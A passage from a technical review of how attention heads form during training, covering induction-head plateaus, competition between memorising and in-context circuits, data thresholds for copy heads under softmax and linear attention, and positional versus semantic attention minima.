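If the 4-gram and in-context parts have weights in the ratio $\alpha^\star$ to 1, the plateau lasts, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{(\alpha^\star+1)^2\,L\,\log(1/\sigma_{\text{init}})}{w^{\star2}} .$$

Here $L$ is the sequence length, $\sigma_{\text{init}}$ the size of the starting weights and $w^{\star2}$ the match strength in the target.

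A short calculation shows where each factor comes from. Suppose tokens are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one, and the loss is half the squared error. The in-context part makes up a share $c=1/(1+\alpha^\star)$ of the target. Let the second-layer head have output strength $v$ and a query and a key weight that both equal $w$. When matching is weak, the loss on this part is approximately

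$$\frac{1}{2L}\Big[(c-v)^2+\big(c\,w^{\star2}-v\,w^2\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term brings $v$ close to $c$ in a time of order $L$. The second then gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx\frac{c^2w^{\star2}}{L}\,w=\frac{w^{\star2}}{(1+\alpha^\star)^2L}\,w .$$

The growth rate of $w$ is proportional to $w$ itself, so $w$ grows exponentially from $\sigma_{\text{init}}$ and takes the time in the formula to reach a noticeable size. Doubling the sequence length makes the plateau twice as long, as does reducing the starting weights from 0.01 to 0.0001. Raising $\alpha^\star$ from 1 to 3 makes it four times as long.

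Wang and colleagues name two causes of the delay, and both appear in this calculation. The first is that the match score is the product of a query weight and a key weight, which both start small and slow each other's growth, whereas positional attention depends directly on a single trainable bias. The second is the relative size of the target's two parts. When the 4-gram part dominates, the in-context part makes up a smaller share of the target and so has a smaller gradient.

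Gibson and colleagues' reduced model represents the match strength as a single number with its own gradient, and their plateau formula does not include the logarithm of the starting size. Otherwise, the two results have the same cause. In both, the gradient has to pass through nearly uniform attention over a long sequence.

The theorem does not explain how the previous-token head forms, because the first stage of training fits that head and then freezes it. The plateau therefore comes entirely from the second layer. In the first layer, Wang and colleagues use a relative bias that excludes the current token and lowers the attention score by a trainable amount $r$ for each additional position back. The previous token then gets at least $1-e^{-r}$ of the weight, which is 99.3% for $r=5$, however long the sequence is.

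### A finite set of chains

Between one fixed chain and a new chain for every sequence lies a training set of $K$ chains. Gibson and colleagues drew $K$ transition matrices with ten states, kept them fixed, and generated each training sequence of up to 256 tokens from one of them. A network can then store the matrices and use the context only to recognise which one is in use. Its prediction becomes

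$$\hat\pi(s'\mid s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(k\mid s_1,\dots,s_n)\;\pi_k(s'\mid s).$$

Recognising a known chain takes less evidence than estimating an unknown one. Suppose there are only two chains, which repeat the current token with probability 0.8 and 0.2. If eight of the first ten transitions are repeats, the first chain is $4^6=4{,}096$ times as likely as the second, so the network can predict a repeat with probability almost exactly 0.8. A network that counts bigrams can use only the transitions from the current token. If four of five such transitions were repeats, its add-one estimate would be 0.71. In the ten-state task with 128 chains, the ideal recogniser came close to its best loss after about 100 tokens, whereas bigram counting needed about 10,000 to reach a comparable loss.

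The trained two-layer transformers, which had feed-forward layers, moved between four solutions.

| Solution | Source of the prediction | First-layer attention | Second-layer attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context unigram | token frequencies in the sequence | spread out | no matching |
| In-context bigram | pair counts in the sequence | previous token | tokens that followed the current one earlier |
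| Memorised, recognised by frequencies | stored matrix | spread out | no matching |
| Memorised, recognised by pairs | stored matrix | previous token | spread out |

All networks first came close to the in-context unigram solution. Networks trained on few chains then learned to recognise chains by their token frequencies, and later, gradually, by token pairs. Networks trained on many chains switched abruptly to the in-context bigram solution. Those trained on an intermediate number formed an induction head but later replaced it with the memorised solution.

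A model can have a strong previous-token head without having an induction head. In the memorising circuit, the first layer also copies the previous token, but a feed-forward layer then maps each pair of neighbouring tokens to a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i)$. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence, and a second feed-forward layer combines the average with the current token to retrieve the stored probabilities.

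The pair vectors have to be nonlinear, because if $\lambda$ were a sum of one term per token, the average would contain only token frequencies and no information about pairs.

To test what the average contains, Gibson and colleagues replaced the second attention layer's output with its output for a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted the next token according to the other chain. A decoding test indicated that the average represents which chain is in use rather than the pair statistics.

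Successful prediction on new chains, even together with previous-token attention, does not prove that a network has learned an induction head. When Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to attend uniformly, which rules out an induction head, networks with about 100 embedding dimensions still learned in-context bigram prediction. That is enough to hold all 100 pair frequencies in the average. Identifying an induction head therefore also requires checking the second layer's attention.

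### A race between circuits

The switch from memorising to forming an induction head came at about $K=94$. Gibson and colleagues counted an induction head as present if, on average, more than 45% of the second layer's attention went to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Sixty-four runs at $K=94$ that differed only in their random seed split into two groups, one that formed the head early and one that still had none after 50,000 steps.

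The proposed explanation is a race. Suppose two partly formed circuits give the observed next token probabilities $\hat\pi_a$ and $\hat\pi_b$, and the network mixes them as

$$\hat\pi=\vartheta\hat\pi_a+(1-\vartheta)\hat\pi_b .$$

The gradient raises $\vartheta$ when $\hat\pi_a$ is larger. $\vartheta$ also multiplies the gradient that trains circuit $a$, and $1-\vartheta$ multiplies the gradient that trains circuit $b$. So a small early lead speeds up one circuit and slows the other, even if the slower one would eventually predict better. Memorising takes longer as $K$ grows, but the time to form an induction head does not depend on $K$. Above some number of chains, training therefore settles on the induction head.

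Gibson and colleagues tested this with two interventions. In the first, they cut the gradient through previous-token attention to a tenth of its size, without changing the network's output for given weights. This delayed the induction head but not early memorisation, which relies on token frequencies, and roughly doubled the threshold. In the second, they gave the second feed-forward layer the identity of the chain that had produced the sequence. This sped up memorisation and raised the threshold about tenfold.

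The gradient change is the cleaner test because it affects only speed. Supplying the chain's identity also makes the memorised prediction more accurate, since the network no longer has to infer the chain from a short context. This added accuracy may partly explain the larger shift.

Networks that form an induction head first can still switch to memorisation later. Even above $K=94$, the ideal memorised solution has a lower training loss, and many networks eventually moved towards it. The time this took grew steeply with $K$, roughly in proportion to $(K_2-K)^{-2}$ with $K_2\approx7{,}000$. Above $K_2$, the induction head should persist indefinitely. The share of chains that networks memorised gives a separate estimate of this threshold, since it began to fall above about 256 chains and would reach zero near 5,000. Both estimates are rough because they are extrapolations.

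The likely cause is limited storage. In a small model of the memorising circuit, memorising stopped being advantageous above a certain number of chains. Removing one of the two hidden layers from the network that retrieves the transition probabilities lowered that number about tenfold, while changing the depth of the network that encodes the pairs barely affected it.

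## How much data a copy head needs

Most of the theory so far assumes unlimited training data. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many training sequences a single attention layer needs before copying the previous token becomes its best solution. They find that the answer depends on whether the layer uses softmax. With softmax, attention jumps to the previous token at a critical amount of data, whereas without softmax it first spreads evenly over the sequence and then gradually shifts to that token.

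### The copy task

The training set has $P$ sequences, each with $L$ tokens drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. At each position, the model must return the previous token. The sequence is treated as circular, so at the first position the model must return the last token.

The model is one attention head with trained token and position embeddings, an output matrix and no causal mask. The loss is squared error. One version uses softmax attention, and the other uses linear attention, which theorists often choose because it is easier to analyse. In linear attention, each weight is the score divided by $L$, so weights can be negative or all zero.

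### A probability for each attention pattern

The theory is Bayesian. It starts with a probability distribution over weights (the prior) and updates it with the data to get a new distribution (the posterior), rather than following training step by step. The prior makes small weights more probable than large ones. The update assumes that the targets equal the model's output plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The most probable weights then minimise the usual training error plus weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A larger $\sigma^2$ reduces the data's influence on the posterior.

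Lavie and colleagues average over the weights to get a posterior over attention patterns, that is, over the $L\times L$ matrix $G$ of attention weights. With $L=25$ it has 625 entries. Apart from the link between each position and the one before it, all positions play the same role in the task, so the paper reduces the matrix to two patterns:

$$G=\frac{u}{L}\,\mathbf 1+\frac{c}{\sqrt L}\,C .$$

Every entry of $\mathbf 1$ is one, while $C$ has ones where a position attends to its predecessor and zeros elsewhere. The order parameter $u$ measures the strength of uniform attention, and $c$ measures the strength of copying. Uniform softmax attention has $u=1$ and $c=0$, and perfect copying has $u=0$ and $c=\sqrt L$.

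This form assumes that attention is purely positional, meaning it is the same for every sequence. The scores could also depend on token content, but the content of independent tokens gives no information about where the previous token is. In networks trained with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, the two patterns accounted for essentially all of the learned attention.

### What each pattern costs and gains

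The most probable pattern minimises the negative log posterior, $F$. The prior raises $F$ according to the weights a pattern requires, and the data lower $F$ according to the error the pattern removes.

For linear attention, we can explain the leading penalties by counting the scores each pattern needs. Uniform attention needs a score of $u$ for every pair of positions. The model can produce this by giving all $V^2$ pairs of tokens the same score, which gives a penalty of $V^2u^2$. Copying needs a score of $\sqrt L\,c$ for each of $L$ separate pairs of positions, which gives a penalty of $L^2c^2$. Lavie and colleagues determined the exact coefficients numerically. With $L=25$ and $V=5$, the exact penalties are $17.4\,u^2$ for uniform attention and $601\,c^2$ for copying.

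When both strengths are small and $L$ is much larger than $V$, leaving out a common factor and a weak coupling between $u$ and $c$,

$$F\approx V^2u^2+L^2c^2-\frac{P^2}{\sigma^4}\Big(\frac{L^2}{V^2}\,u^2+\frac{L}{V}\,c^2\Big).$$

The benefit grows with $P^2$ because more data give the errors more weight and also justify a larger output matrix. Setting cost equal to benefit gives two thresholds:

$$P_{\text{pool}}\approx\frac{\sigma^2V^2}{L},\qquad P_{\text{copy}}\approx\sigma^2\sqrt{LV}.$$

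The approximations behind the theory require $\sigma^2$ to exceed the total error on a sequence, so Lavie and colleagues let $\sigma^2$ grow in proportion to $L$. Their published thresholds therefore scale as $V^2$ for uniform pooling and $L^{3/2}V^{1/2}$ for copying. With a fixed $\sigma^2$, both scalings would be divided by $L$.

### Linear attention: pooling, then copying

The best solution can change in three ways as the data increase. In a second-order transition, an order parameter is zero up to a threshold and then grows continuously, as the magnetisation of iron does when it cools. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps, as density does when water boils. A crossover is a fast but smooth change without a threshold. Both transitions are sharp only in an infinitely large system. Here, the scale of $F$ corresponds to system size.

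Linear attention starts with a second-order transition. Reversing the sign of both $u$ and $c$ leaves $F$ unchanged, because the output matrix can reverse its sign too. Near the threshold, $F$ therefore contains only even powers of the pooling strength:

$$F(u)=r\,u^2+k\,u^4,\qquad k>0 .$$

If $r$ is positive, the minimum is at $u=0$. Once there is enough data to make $r$ negative, the minimum moves continuously away from zero, to $u=\pm\sqrt{-r/2k}$.

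The two patterns are weakly coupled, so $c$ becomes slightly non-zero as soon as $u$ does. When the amount of data reaches the copying threshold, $c$ grows quickly from this small value. Copying therefore has a crossover, rather than the second transition of this kind that it would have if the patterns were independent. The threshold gives only the approximate location of the crossover, because the formula describes solutions near $u=c=0$ and the model has already moved away from that point.

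Lavie and colleagues compare the pooling stage to the in-context unigram predictions that Edelman and colleagues observed. The resemblance is limited because the tokens are drawn uniformly, which makes their frequencies almost useless for prediction. With five tokens, outputting zero gives a squared error of 1 per position, and always giving each token a probability of 1/5 lowers it to 0.8. Using the current sequence's token frequencies instead lowers it only slightly further, to 0.768 for $L=25$, and only because the average includes the target itself. The constant prediction accounts for more than 99% of the early benefit of pooling.

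### Softmax attention: a jump

Softmax weights always sum to one, so the model starts out with uniform attention and has no separate pooling transition. Only one order parameter remains. We can describe it by $s$, the amount by which the previous token's score exceeds all the others. The weight on that token is then $w=e^s/(e^s+L-1)$. If $q$ is the sum of the squared attention weights at one position, the quantity to minimise is, up to a common factor,

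$$F(s)\approx s^2-\frac{P}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{V-1}{V}\,\frac{w^2}{q+V\sigma^2/(PL)} .$$

The penalty rises steadily with $s$. The benefit is small at first, because a small lead in the score barely changes $w$, then rises steeply and levels off. So $F$ can have two minima, one near uniform attention and one with clear copying. The table gives their positions for $L=25$, $V=5$ and $\sigma^2=30$, with the prior's other scale factors set to one.

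| Training sequences | Previous-token weight, near-uniform minimum | Previous-token weight, copying minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2% | none |
| 250 | 5.2% | none |
| 276 | 5.7% | 19% |
| 300 | none | 22% |
| 800 | none | 36% |

At about 276 sequences, both minima are equally deep, and the best solution jumps from one to the other. Lavie and colleagues put this point at roughly 300. Even at 800 sequences, attention at the copying minimum is far from sharply focused on the previous token. The prior keeps the attention scores small, and the output matrix can partly compensate for diffuse attention.

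The size of the jump also explains how the threshold depends on $L$. Averaging $L$ random tokens produces noise of size about $1/\sqrt L$, so the previous token begins to stand out when its weight is about $1/\sqrt L$. This requires $e^s\approx\sqrt L$, or $s\approx\tfrac12\ln L$, which carries a penalty of $\tfrac14\ln^2L$. Copying becomes worthwhile when $P$ is of order $\sigma^2\ln^2L$, which becomes $L\ln^2L$ when $\sigma^2$ grows with $L$. In linear attention, the score has to grow like a power of $L$ instead of a logarithm.

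### How the thresholds grow with length

The leading term is $L^{3/2}$ for linear attention and $L\ln^2L$ for softmax. From $L=25$ to $L=100$, these grow by similar factors, 8.0 and 8.2. The advantage of softmax appears only at greater lengths: from $L=100$ to $L=10{,}000$, the factors are 1,000 for linear attention and 400 for softmax.

These are the leading terms of the published formulas, without the constants and smaller terms. With $V=5$ and $\sigma^2=1.2L$, they give the following numbers of training sequences.

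| Length $L$ | Pooling, linear | Copying, linear | Copying, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23 | 322 | 252 |
| 100 | 28 | 2,657 | 1,849 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 2.7 million | 665,000 |

The softmax column uses an approximation, which is why its first entry is 252 instead of 276. Lavie and colleagues describe the advantage of softmax as a factor of order $\sqrt{LV}$, which would be about 220 at $L=10{,}000$. Their formulas give only about a fourfold advantage at that length. The $\sqrt{LV}$ estimate is larger because it leaves out the logarithms.

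*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) finds that softmax attention also outperforms linear attention on a different task, a regression problem whose answer depends on a single token at a random location. With unlimited data, softmax attention reaches the lowest possible error, while linear attention does not. With limited data, softmax is no longer optimal but still consistently does better than linear attention.

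The softmax threshold describes the best solution, but training may not reach it, because a network can stay at the near-uniform minimum after copying has become better. For $L=25$, both minima exist only between about 266 and 297 sequences, but for long sequences the same expression implies that the near-uniform minimum persists until $P$ is about $0.18\,\sigma^2L\,V/(V-1)$. At $L=10{,}000$ that is roughly 28 million sequences, about 40 times the threshold in the table. This estimate comes from the reduced formula and is not a result about gradient descent, but it suggests that long sequences could require much more data in practice than $L\ln^2L$.

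### Tests with trained networks

Lavie and colleagues trained networks with $L=25$, $V=5$, $\sigma^2=30$ and 10,000 embedding dimensions on 14 dataset sizes from 1 to 800 sequences, with ten networks per size. They used Adam first, then Langevin sampling, which adds random noise to gradient descent with weight decay. If it runs long enough, Langevin sampling draws weights from the posterior distribution.

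As predicted, the copying order parameter in the softmax networks jumped near 300 sequences, and the loss dropped abruptly at the same point. The nearest dataset sizes tested were 275 and 300, too far apart to tell whether the jump occurs where the minima are equally deep or where the near-uniform minimum disappears. In further experiments that varied $L$ and $V$, the drop in loss followed the predicted boundary.

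Linear networks did not use attention at 20 sequences and attended uniformly at 100. The copy pattern began to appear at 300 and was clear at 800. For the same settings, the paper gives two values for the first transition: about 23 sequences, which is the theoretical threshold, and about 100, which comes from the description of the experiments. The lower value fits the evidence better, because the paper also shows 100 sequences as a point after the transition and its appendix reports that attention departs from zero at about 20.

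The agreement is close, but two choices make the test less demanding. First, Lavie and colleagues excluded the linear-attention runs in which Adam ended in a worse local minimum. They selected runs by loss, not by agreement with the theory. All softmax runs reached the better minimum. Second, they started the Langevin runs from the weights Adam had found, so the two methods are not fully independent checks. Near the crossover for linear attention, the Langevin samples fluctuated more than the theory predicts, and part of their attention lay outside the two patterns.

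### From the copy task to an induction head

The numbers apply to a much easier problem than the one a previous-token head solves in a language model. Here the head receives the correct answer at every position during training, whereas in a two-layer transformer, copying in the first layer does little to reduce the loss until the second layer has begun to match tokens. Lavie and colleagues outline an extension to several layers but do not work out its transitions.

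Independent tokens also remove competition between offsets, because every wrong position is equally useless. In a Markov chain, by contrast, tokens two or three places back carry some information about the current one. A causal mask would make positions unequal, because early positions would average over far fewer tokens than late ones.

The amount of data needed also depends on the position encoding. Copying requires more sequences to become advantageous partly because the model has to store each pair of neighbouring positions separately. A relative bias removes that requirement, so copying should become advantageous with fewer sequences.

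The theory assumes that each network trains to completion on a fixed dataset, whereas the quadratic waiting time that Muşat and colleagues derived is how long training takes when data are unlimited. A model that sees each text only once gets more data as it trains, so neither result alone predicts when its copy head will appear.

### Whether the jump comes without warning

Lavie and colleagues conclude that the softmax jump has no precursor, which makes copying "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". In their appendix, however, they claim only that the order parameter need not change smoothly before the jump. They contrast the jump with the first transition in linear attention, where the minimum of $F$ becomes flat near the threshold and fluctuations grow.

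Even for softmax, the formula implies a small early change. In the table for $L=25$, the weight on the previous token rises from 4% under uniform attention to 5.7% just before the jump. One could measure this rise by averaging over many positions and networks. The rise shrinks as sequences get longer. At $L=10{,}000$, the weight just before the jump would be less than 1.01 times its uniform value. The claim is therefore nearly right for long sequences, if one looks only at fully trained networks below the threshold. But the theory also predicts where the threshold lies, and Lavie and colleagues suggest using it to forecast when copying will emerge in larger models.

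The claim is also about networks trained separately, each on more data than the last. It does not cover changes within a single training run, where Gibson and colleagues found that previous-token attention grows steadily before the loss falls.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, measured how attention to the correct positions grows during training on a task that requires attention to fixed positions. A one-layer transformer had to add each pair of neighbouring numbers in a list, modulo 17. The share of attention on the correct positions rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved, and eventually reached about 0.8. Multiplying the attention to those positions by ten from the start made the model converge sooner, and reducing it delayed convergence. When the model had the correct attention pattern from the start, the loss plateau disappeared.

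Gopalani and Hu's main experiments used linear attention, though they report similar results with softmax. So the loss can fall suddenly during training even with the kind of attention that, according to Lavie and colleagues, should move to copying gradually as the dataset grows. An abrupt change during training is therefore not evidence of a first-order transition as the amount of data grows. Gopalani and Hu's experiments provide little evidence about copying itself, because their copying task had only a very brief plateau.

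This kind of warning requires knowing which attention to measure, which is harder in a language model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that the probability of the correct token jumps at different training steps for different examples of the same task. The outputs on a few examples are therefore little help in predicting what the model will do on others. On a copying task, however, most models relied on many of the same heads across examples, so measuring those heads may be more informative than watching the outputs.

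## The transition between positional and semantic attention

Only positional attention is useful in the copy task, but many other tasks can be solved with either positional or semantic attention. Cui and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to report, for every letter in a sequence of 15, how often that letter occurs. They trained two versions on 35,000 sequences, one whose attention scores could use only positions and one whose scores could use only letters. Both versions got more than 99.8% of the test answers right. The semantic version attended more to identical letters, while the positional version had nearly the same attention pattern for every sequence and its feed-forward layer did the counting.

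Cui and colleagues then made all the weights trainable, added a little noise and trained both networks for another 100 epochs. The weights moved about 0.5, compared with about 160 in the first round of training, and each network kept its kind of attention. So the loss has at least two minima, or nearly flat regions that act like minima, and the task alone does not determine which one training finds.

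### A target with two parts

To calculate which minimum is lower, Cui and colleagues use a simpler model. Each token is an independent random Gaussian vector with $d$ coordinates. At each position the model must output a mixture of the tokens in the sequence, and the correct mixture is

$$y(x)=\Big[(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{x\,Q_\star Q_\star^\top x^\top}{d}\Big)+\omega A\Big]\,x .$$

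The hidden vector $Q_\star$ defines the semantic part, in which two tokens have a high score if their projections on $Q_\star$ are large and have the same sign. The positional part is a matrix $A$ that is the same for every sequence. The task is purely semantic at $\omega=0$ and purely positional at $\omega=1$.

A single softmax head has to learn this target:

$$f_Q(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{(x+p)\,QQ^\top(x+p)^\top}{d}\Big)(x+p).$$

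The model uses the same trainable vector $Q$ for queries and keys, so its score matrix has rank one, and it has no value matrix. The position vectors $p$ are fixed. Training minimises the squared error plus a weight decay term.

The main example has two tokens, whose coordinates have variance $\sigma^2=0.25$. The matrix $A$ puts 60% of each token's weight on itself and 40% on the other token. The positional vector is $p$ for the first position and $-p$ for the second. At $d=1{,}000$, a token vector has a length of about 16 and $p$ has a length of 1, but position can still have a large effect on the scores if $Q$ points along $p$.

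Two overlaps describe what $Q$ has learned. $\theta$ measures its alignment with the target's content direction, and $m$ measures its alignment with the position vector:

$$\theta=\frac{\sigma^2\,Q^\top Q_\star}{d},\qquad m=\frac{Q^\top p}{\sqrt d}.$$

If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the projections of the two input vectors on $Q$, divided by $\sqrt d$, the first token gives itself the weight

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-h_1(h_1-h_2)}} .$$

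In a purely positional head, $h_1$ and $h_2$ would be $m$ and $-m$, and this weight would be 0.6 at $m=0.45$. But $Q$ also has a projection on the random tokens, so the head can never be completely positional. Even if $Q$ points exactly along $p$, each $h_i$ fluctuates with a standard deviation of $m/2$, which at $m=0.45$ makes the attention weight vary by about 0.08 from sequence to sequence.

### Reducing training to a few equations

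In the theory, $d$ and the number of training sequences $n$ go to infinity together, while the sample complexity $\alpha=n/d$ and the sequence length stay fixed. At $d=1{,}000$, $\alpha=2$ means 2,000 sequences.

For new sequences, the projections on $Q$ and $Q_\star$ are Gaussian, and their distribution depends only on $\theta$, $m$ and the length of $Q$. The test error is therefore a function of these three numbers. The training error is harder to calculate because $Q$ depends on the training sequences. Cui and colleagues derive a set of equations that they solve by iteration:

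1. Start from a guess for the overlaps.
2. For a typical training sequence, find the projections that best balance two costs: the error on this sequence and the distance from the projections that the other sequences would produce. With two tokens, this is a minimisation over two numbers.
3. Average over sequences to get the total pull of the training set towards $Q_\star$ and $p$, and the noise in this pull.
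4. Compute the overlaps that follow from this pull and the weight decay, and repeat until they stop changing.

A stable solution of these equations describes a point where the gradient of the training loss is zero.

This derivation is not fully rigorous. It uses the approximate message passing algorithm, whose fixed points are zero-gradient points of the loss, and assumes without proof that the algorithm converges. Cui and colleagues also do not prove that the lowest-loss solution they found is the global minimum. A second derivation, by the replica method from statistical physics, gives the same equations, but it relies on a symmetry assumption that can fail when the loss is not convex.

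### Two solutions and a threshold

The equations have two solutions of interest. In the positional one, $\theta=0$ and $m>0$, so the head has learned nothing about the content direction. In the semantic one, $\theta>0$ and $m=0$, so the head does not use position. Cui and colleagues found no other solution with a lower training loss.

For a sizeable range of $\omega$, the positional solution has the lower training loss when the amount of data is below a threshold $\alpha_c$, and the semantic solution has the lower loss above it. Both overlaps of the best solution jump at the threshold, as the previous-token weight does in the softmax version of the copy task. The threshold rises with $\omega$ because a weaker semantic part takes more data to identify. The position vector occurs in every input, whereas $Q_\star$ has $d$ unknown coordinates that the model has to learn from the targets.

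Cui and colleagues tested the prediction at $\omega=0.3$ and $d=1{,}000$. They ran gradient descent on the full training set for 5,000 epochs and averaged each point over 24 problem instances. Runs that started at $p$ reached the positional minimum, and those that started at $Q_\star$ reached the semantic one. The difference in training loss, the two overlaps and the test error agreed well with the theory. In further runs at $\alpha=1.5$, with $d$ between 10 and 500, the overlaps at each minimum varied less as $d$ grew, as the theory requires.

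The general pattern also held in several variants of the model. Correlated tokens and separate query and key vectors raised the threshold, while a trainable value matrix made little difference. When $Q$ had a second column, the head could start with one column along $p$ and the other along $Q_\star$, but it then did only about as well as the better of the two pure starts. This is probably because the second column adds to the scores inside the same softmax, whereas the target is a weighted sum of two attention matrices.

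### When a fixed matrix does better

To find out how much the content-based scores contribute, Cui and colleagues compared the head with a linear layer that multiplies the tokens by a trainable matrix $W$. Its weights cannot depend on the tokens, so it is purely positional. With two tokens it has only four parameters, so whenever $n$ is proportional to $d$ it already finds the best possible matrix, which is the average of the target's attention matrix:

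$$W=(1-\omega)\,\mathbb E\big[\text{semantic part}\big]+\omega A .$$

Its remaining error comes from the variation of the semantic part around this average.

The semantic part gives a token an average weight of 0.56 on itself, with a standard deviation of 0.09. For $\omega=0.3$ and unlimited data, the mean squared errors per coordinate are approximately as follows.

| Model | Test error |
|---|---|
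| Uniform attention | 0.0044 |
| Softmax head with $Q$ along $p$ | 0.0028 |
| Linear layer | 0.0020 |
| Softmax head with $Q$ along $Q_\star$ | 0.00035 |

The positional head performs worse than the linear layer because its attention weights also depend on the tokens in a way unrelated to the target. It can reduce this noise only by reducing the norm of $Q$, which also makes its attention more uniform. Even the semantic head has some remaining error, because a single softmax cannot reproduce the mixture exactly.

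In the experiment, the linear layer had lower test error than the softmax head throughout the positional regime, below $\alpha_c$. The softmax head overtook it only above a second threshold, $\alpha_l$, which was at least as high as $\alpha_c$ in every setting tested. The thresholds can differ because at $\alpha_c$ the semantic solution becomes the better fit to the training data, but its $Q$ may still be too poorly aligned with $Q_\star$ to do better than $W$ on new sequences.

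### What random starts reach

When the training set grows past the threshold $\alpha_c$, a different minimum becomes the lowest. This does not imply that a network first attends by position and then switches to content during a single run. The semantic runs were initialized at the target's own weights, which a learner would not know.

Cui and colleagues also trained the head from random weights with Adam, for 2,500 epochs at $\alpha=2$. In 140 runs at $d=100$, some reached the positional minimum and some the semantic one. At larger $d$, fewer runs reached the semantic minimum than the positional one, and many reached neither. So the global minimum does not reliably predict the outcome of ordinary training in this model.

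Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks*, study how training moves away from a random initialization. They use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimating the gradient at each step from a single new sequence, so the number of steps equals the number of samples. Their model is nearly the same head as above, but it outputs the attention matrix itself instead of the mixed tokens, and its weight vector $w$ has a fixed length. They call the semantic overlap $m$ and the positional overlap $e$, but this report keeps its earlier notation, in which $\theta$ is the overlap with the content direction and $m$ is the overlap with the position vector. Both now lie between −1 and 1.

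### How long the start takes

With random starting weights, both overlaps begin at about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.03 for $d=1{,}000$. This model's loss has a saddle point at zero overlap, so the first phase of training is slow. Once an overlap reaches a noticeable size, the rest of training takes fewer samples.

The length of the first phase depends on how flat the loss is near zero overlap. To measure this flatness, Arnaboldi and colleagues write the target as a function $g(z_1,\dots,z_L)$ of the tokens' projections on the hidden direction and expand it in Hermite polynomials. The first four nonconstant polynomials are $z$, $z^2-1$, $z^3-3z$ and $z^4-6z^2+3$, which are uncorrelated when $z$ is Gaussian. The sequence information exponent is the lowest nonzero total degree in this expansion. For example, the target $z_1+z_2$ has exponent 1 and $z_1z_2$ has exponent 2.

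If the exponent is $k$, the loss falls like $\theta^k$ near zero. Apart from constants, gradient flow then gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\theta^{\,k-1},\qquad \theta(0)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

The time to reach a noticeable overlap does not depend on $d$ for $k=1$, grows like $\log d$ for $k=2$, and grows like $d^{k/2-1}$ for $k\ge3$. The gradient from a single sample is noisy, and the noise grows with $d$. If reaching this overlap takes time $\tau$, the noise limits the step size to at most about $1/(d\tau)$, so training needs about $d\tau^2$ samples.

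| Exponent | Example | Samples needed | Leading term at $d=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $z_1+z_2$ | $d$ | 1,000 |
| 2 | $z_1z_2$ | $d\log^2 d$ | 48,000 |
| 3 | $z_1^3-3z_1$ | $d^2$ | 1 million |
| 4 | $z_1^4-6z_1^2+3$ | $d^3$ | 1 billion |

For exponent 2, a later part of the paper gives $d\log d$, which corresponds to a step size of order $1/d$ without the extra logarithm. A softmax head without position vectors gives the same output if all projections change sign, so it can learn targets with odd exponents only after a modification described in an appendix.

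These numbers may help explain why random starts often failed in Cui and colleagues' experiments. The mixed target has exponent 2, and $\alpha=2$ means only 2,000 sequences at $d=1{,}000$. The comparison is only suggestive, because Adam used each sequence 2,500 times, which can extract more information from the same data.

Longer sequences can speed up learning because the head applies the same vector $w$ at every position. Arnaboldi and colleagues compared this design with a network that has a separate vector for each position. For a target that sums $z_\ell^2-1$ over all $L$ positions, the network with the shared vector needed about $L^2$ times fewer samples when both networks used the largest workable step size, and $L$ times fewer when the step sizes were equal. But for the target $z_1^2-z_2^2$, the signals from the two positions cancel, so the network with the shared vector learned nothing,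 while the network with separate vectors learned the target.

### Position vectors open a second way out

Position vectors give the head a second direction in which it can leave the starting point. Arnaboldi and colleagues prove that position vectors can lower the exponent but never raise it. For one target, built from fourth-degree polynomials with different weights for the two tokens, they lower it from 4 to 2. According to the table, this reduces the leading term at $d=1{,}000$ from a billion samples to 48,000. For other targets, the exponent stays the same.

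A lower exponent does not always mean that the model learns the target sooner, because a head counts as having left the start once it overlaps with either direction, even if it has aligned only with $p$. In the example, the position vectors do not move the global minimum, but they add a local minimum that SGD can converge to, so the faster start may lead to a worse solution.

To study this competition, Arnaboldi and colleagues return to a mixed target for two tokens:

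$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(Xw_\star w_\star^\top X^\top\big)+\omega\,\mathrm{softmax}\begin{pmatrix}a^2&-a^2\\-a^2&a^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The number $a$ sets how uneven the positional part is. At $a=1$, each token puts 88% of its weight on itself. Expanding the population loss around zero overlap for $a=1$ gives, up to a common factor and a constant,

$$(0.033-0.083\,\omega)\,m^2-0.055\,(1-\omega)\,\theta^2 .$$

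Each overlap changes exponentially, at a rate proportional to the negative of its coefficient. For $\omega<0.4$, the positional overlap $m$ has a positive coefficient, so it shrinks. Above that value both overlaps grow, and at $\omega=0.64$ they grow equally fast. A large model should therefore become semantic when $\omega$ is below 0.64 and positional when it is above. Arnaboldi and colleagues also find a transition at about 0.64.

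However, the semantic minimum remains the lower of the two up to about $\omega=0.74$, judging by the loss at full alignment with each direction. Between 0.64 and 0.74, training from a random start thus tends to reach the positional solution even though the semantic one has a lower loss. At $\omega=0.67$, for example, the loss is about 0.17 at the semantic minimum and 0.20 at the positional one.

### The possible outcomes

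Varying both $\omega$ and $a$ produces six regimes.

| Minima of the loss | Lower minimum | Path from a random start |
|---|---|---|
| Positional only | positional | to the positional minimum |
| Both | positional | to the positional minimum |
| Both | semantic | to the positional minimum |
| Both | semantic | to the semantic minimum |
| Semantic only | semantic | towards position first, then to the semantic minimum |
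| Semantic only | semantic | directly to the semantic minimum |

The list contains no regime where training ends at a semantic minimum while a positional one has lower loss. When SGD in this model ends at the minimum with the higher loss, that minimum is always positional.

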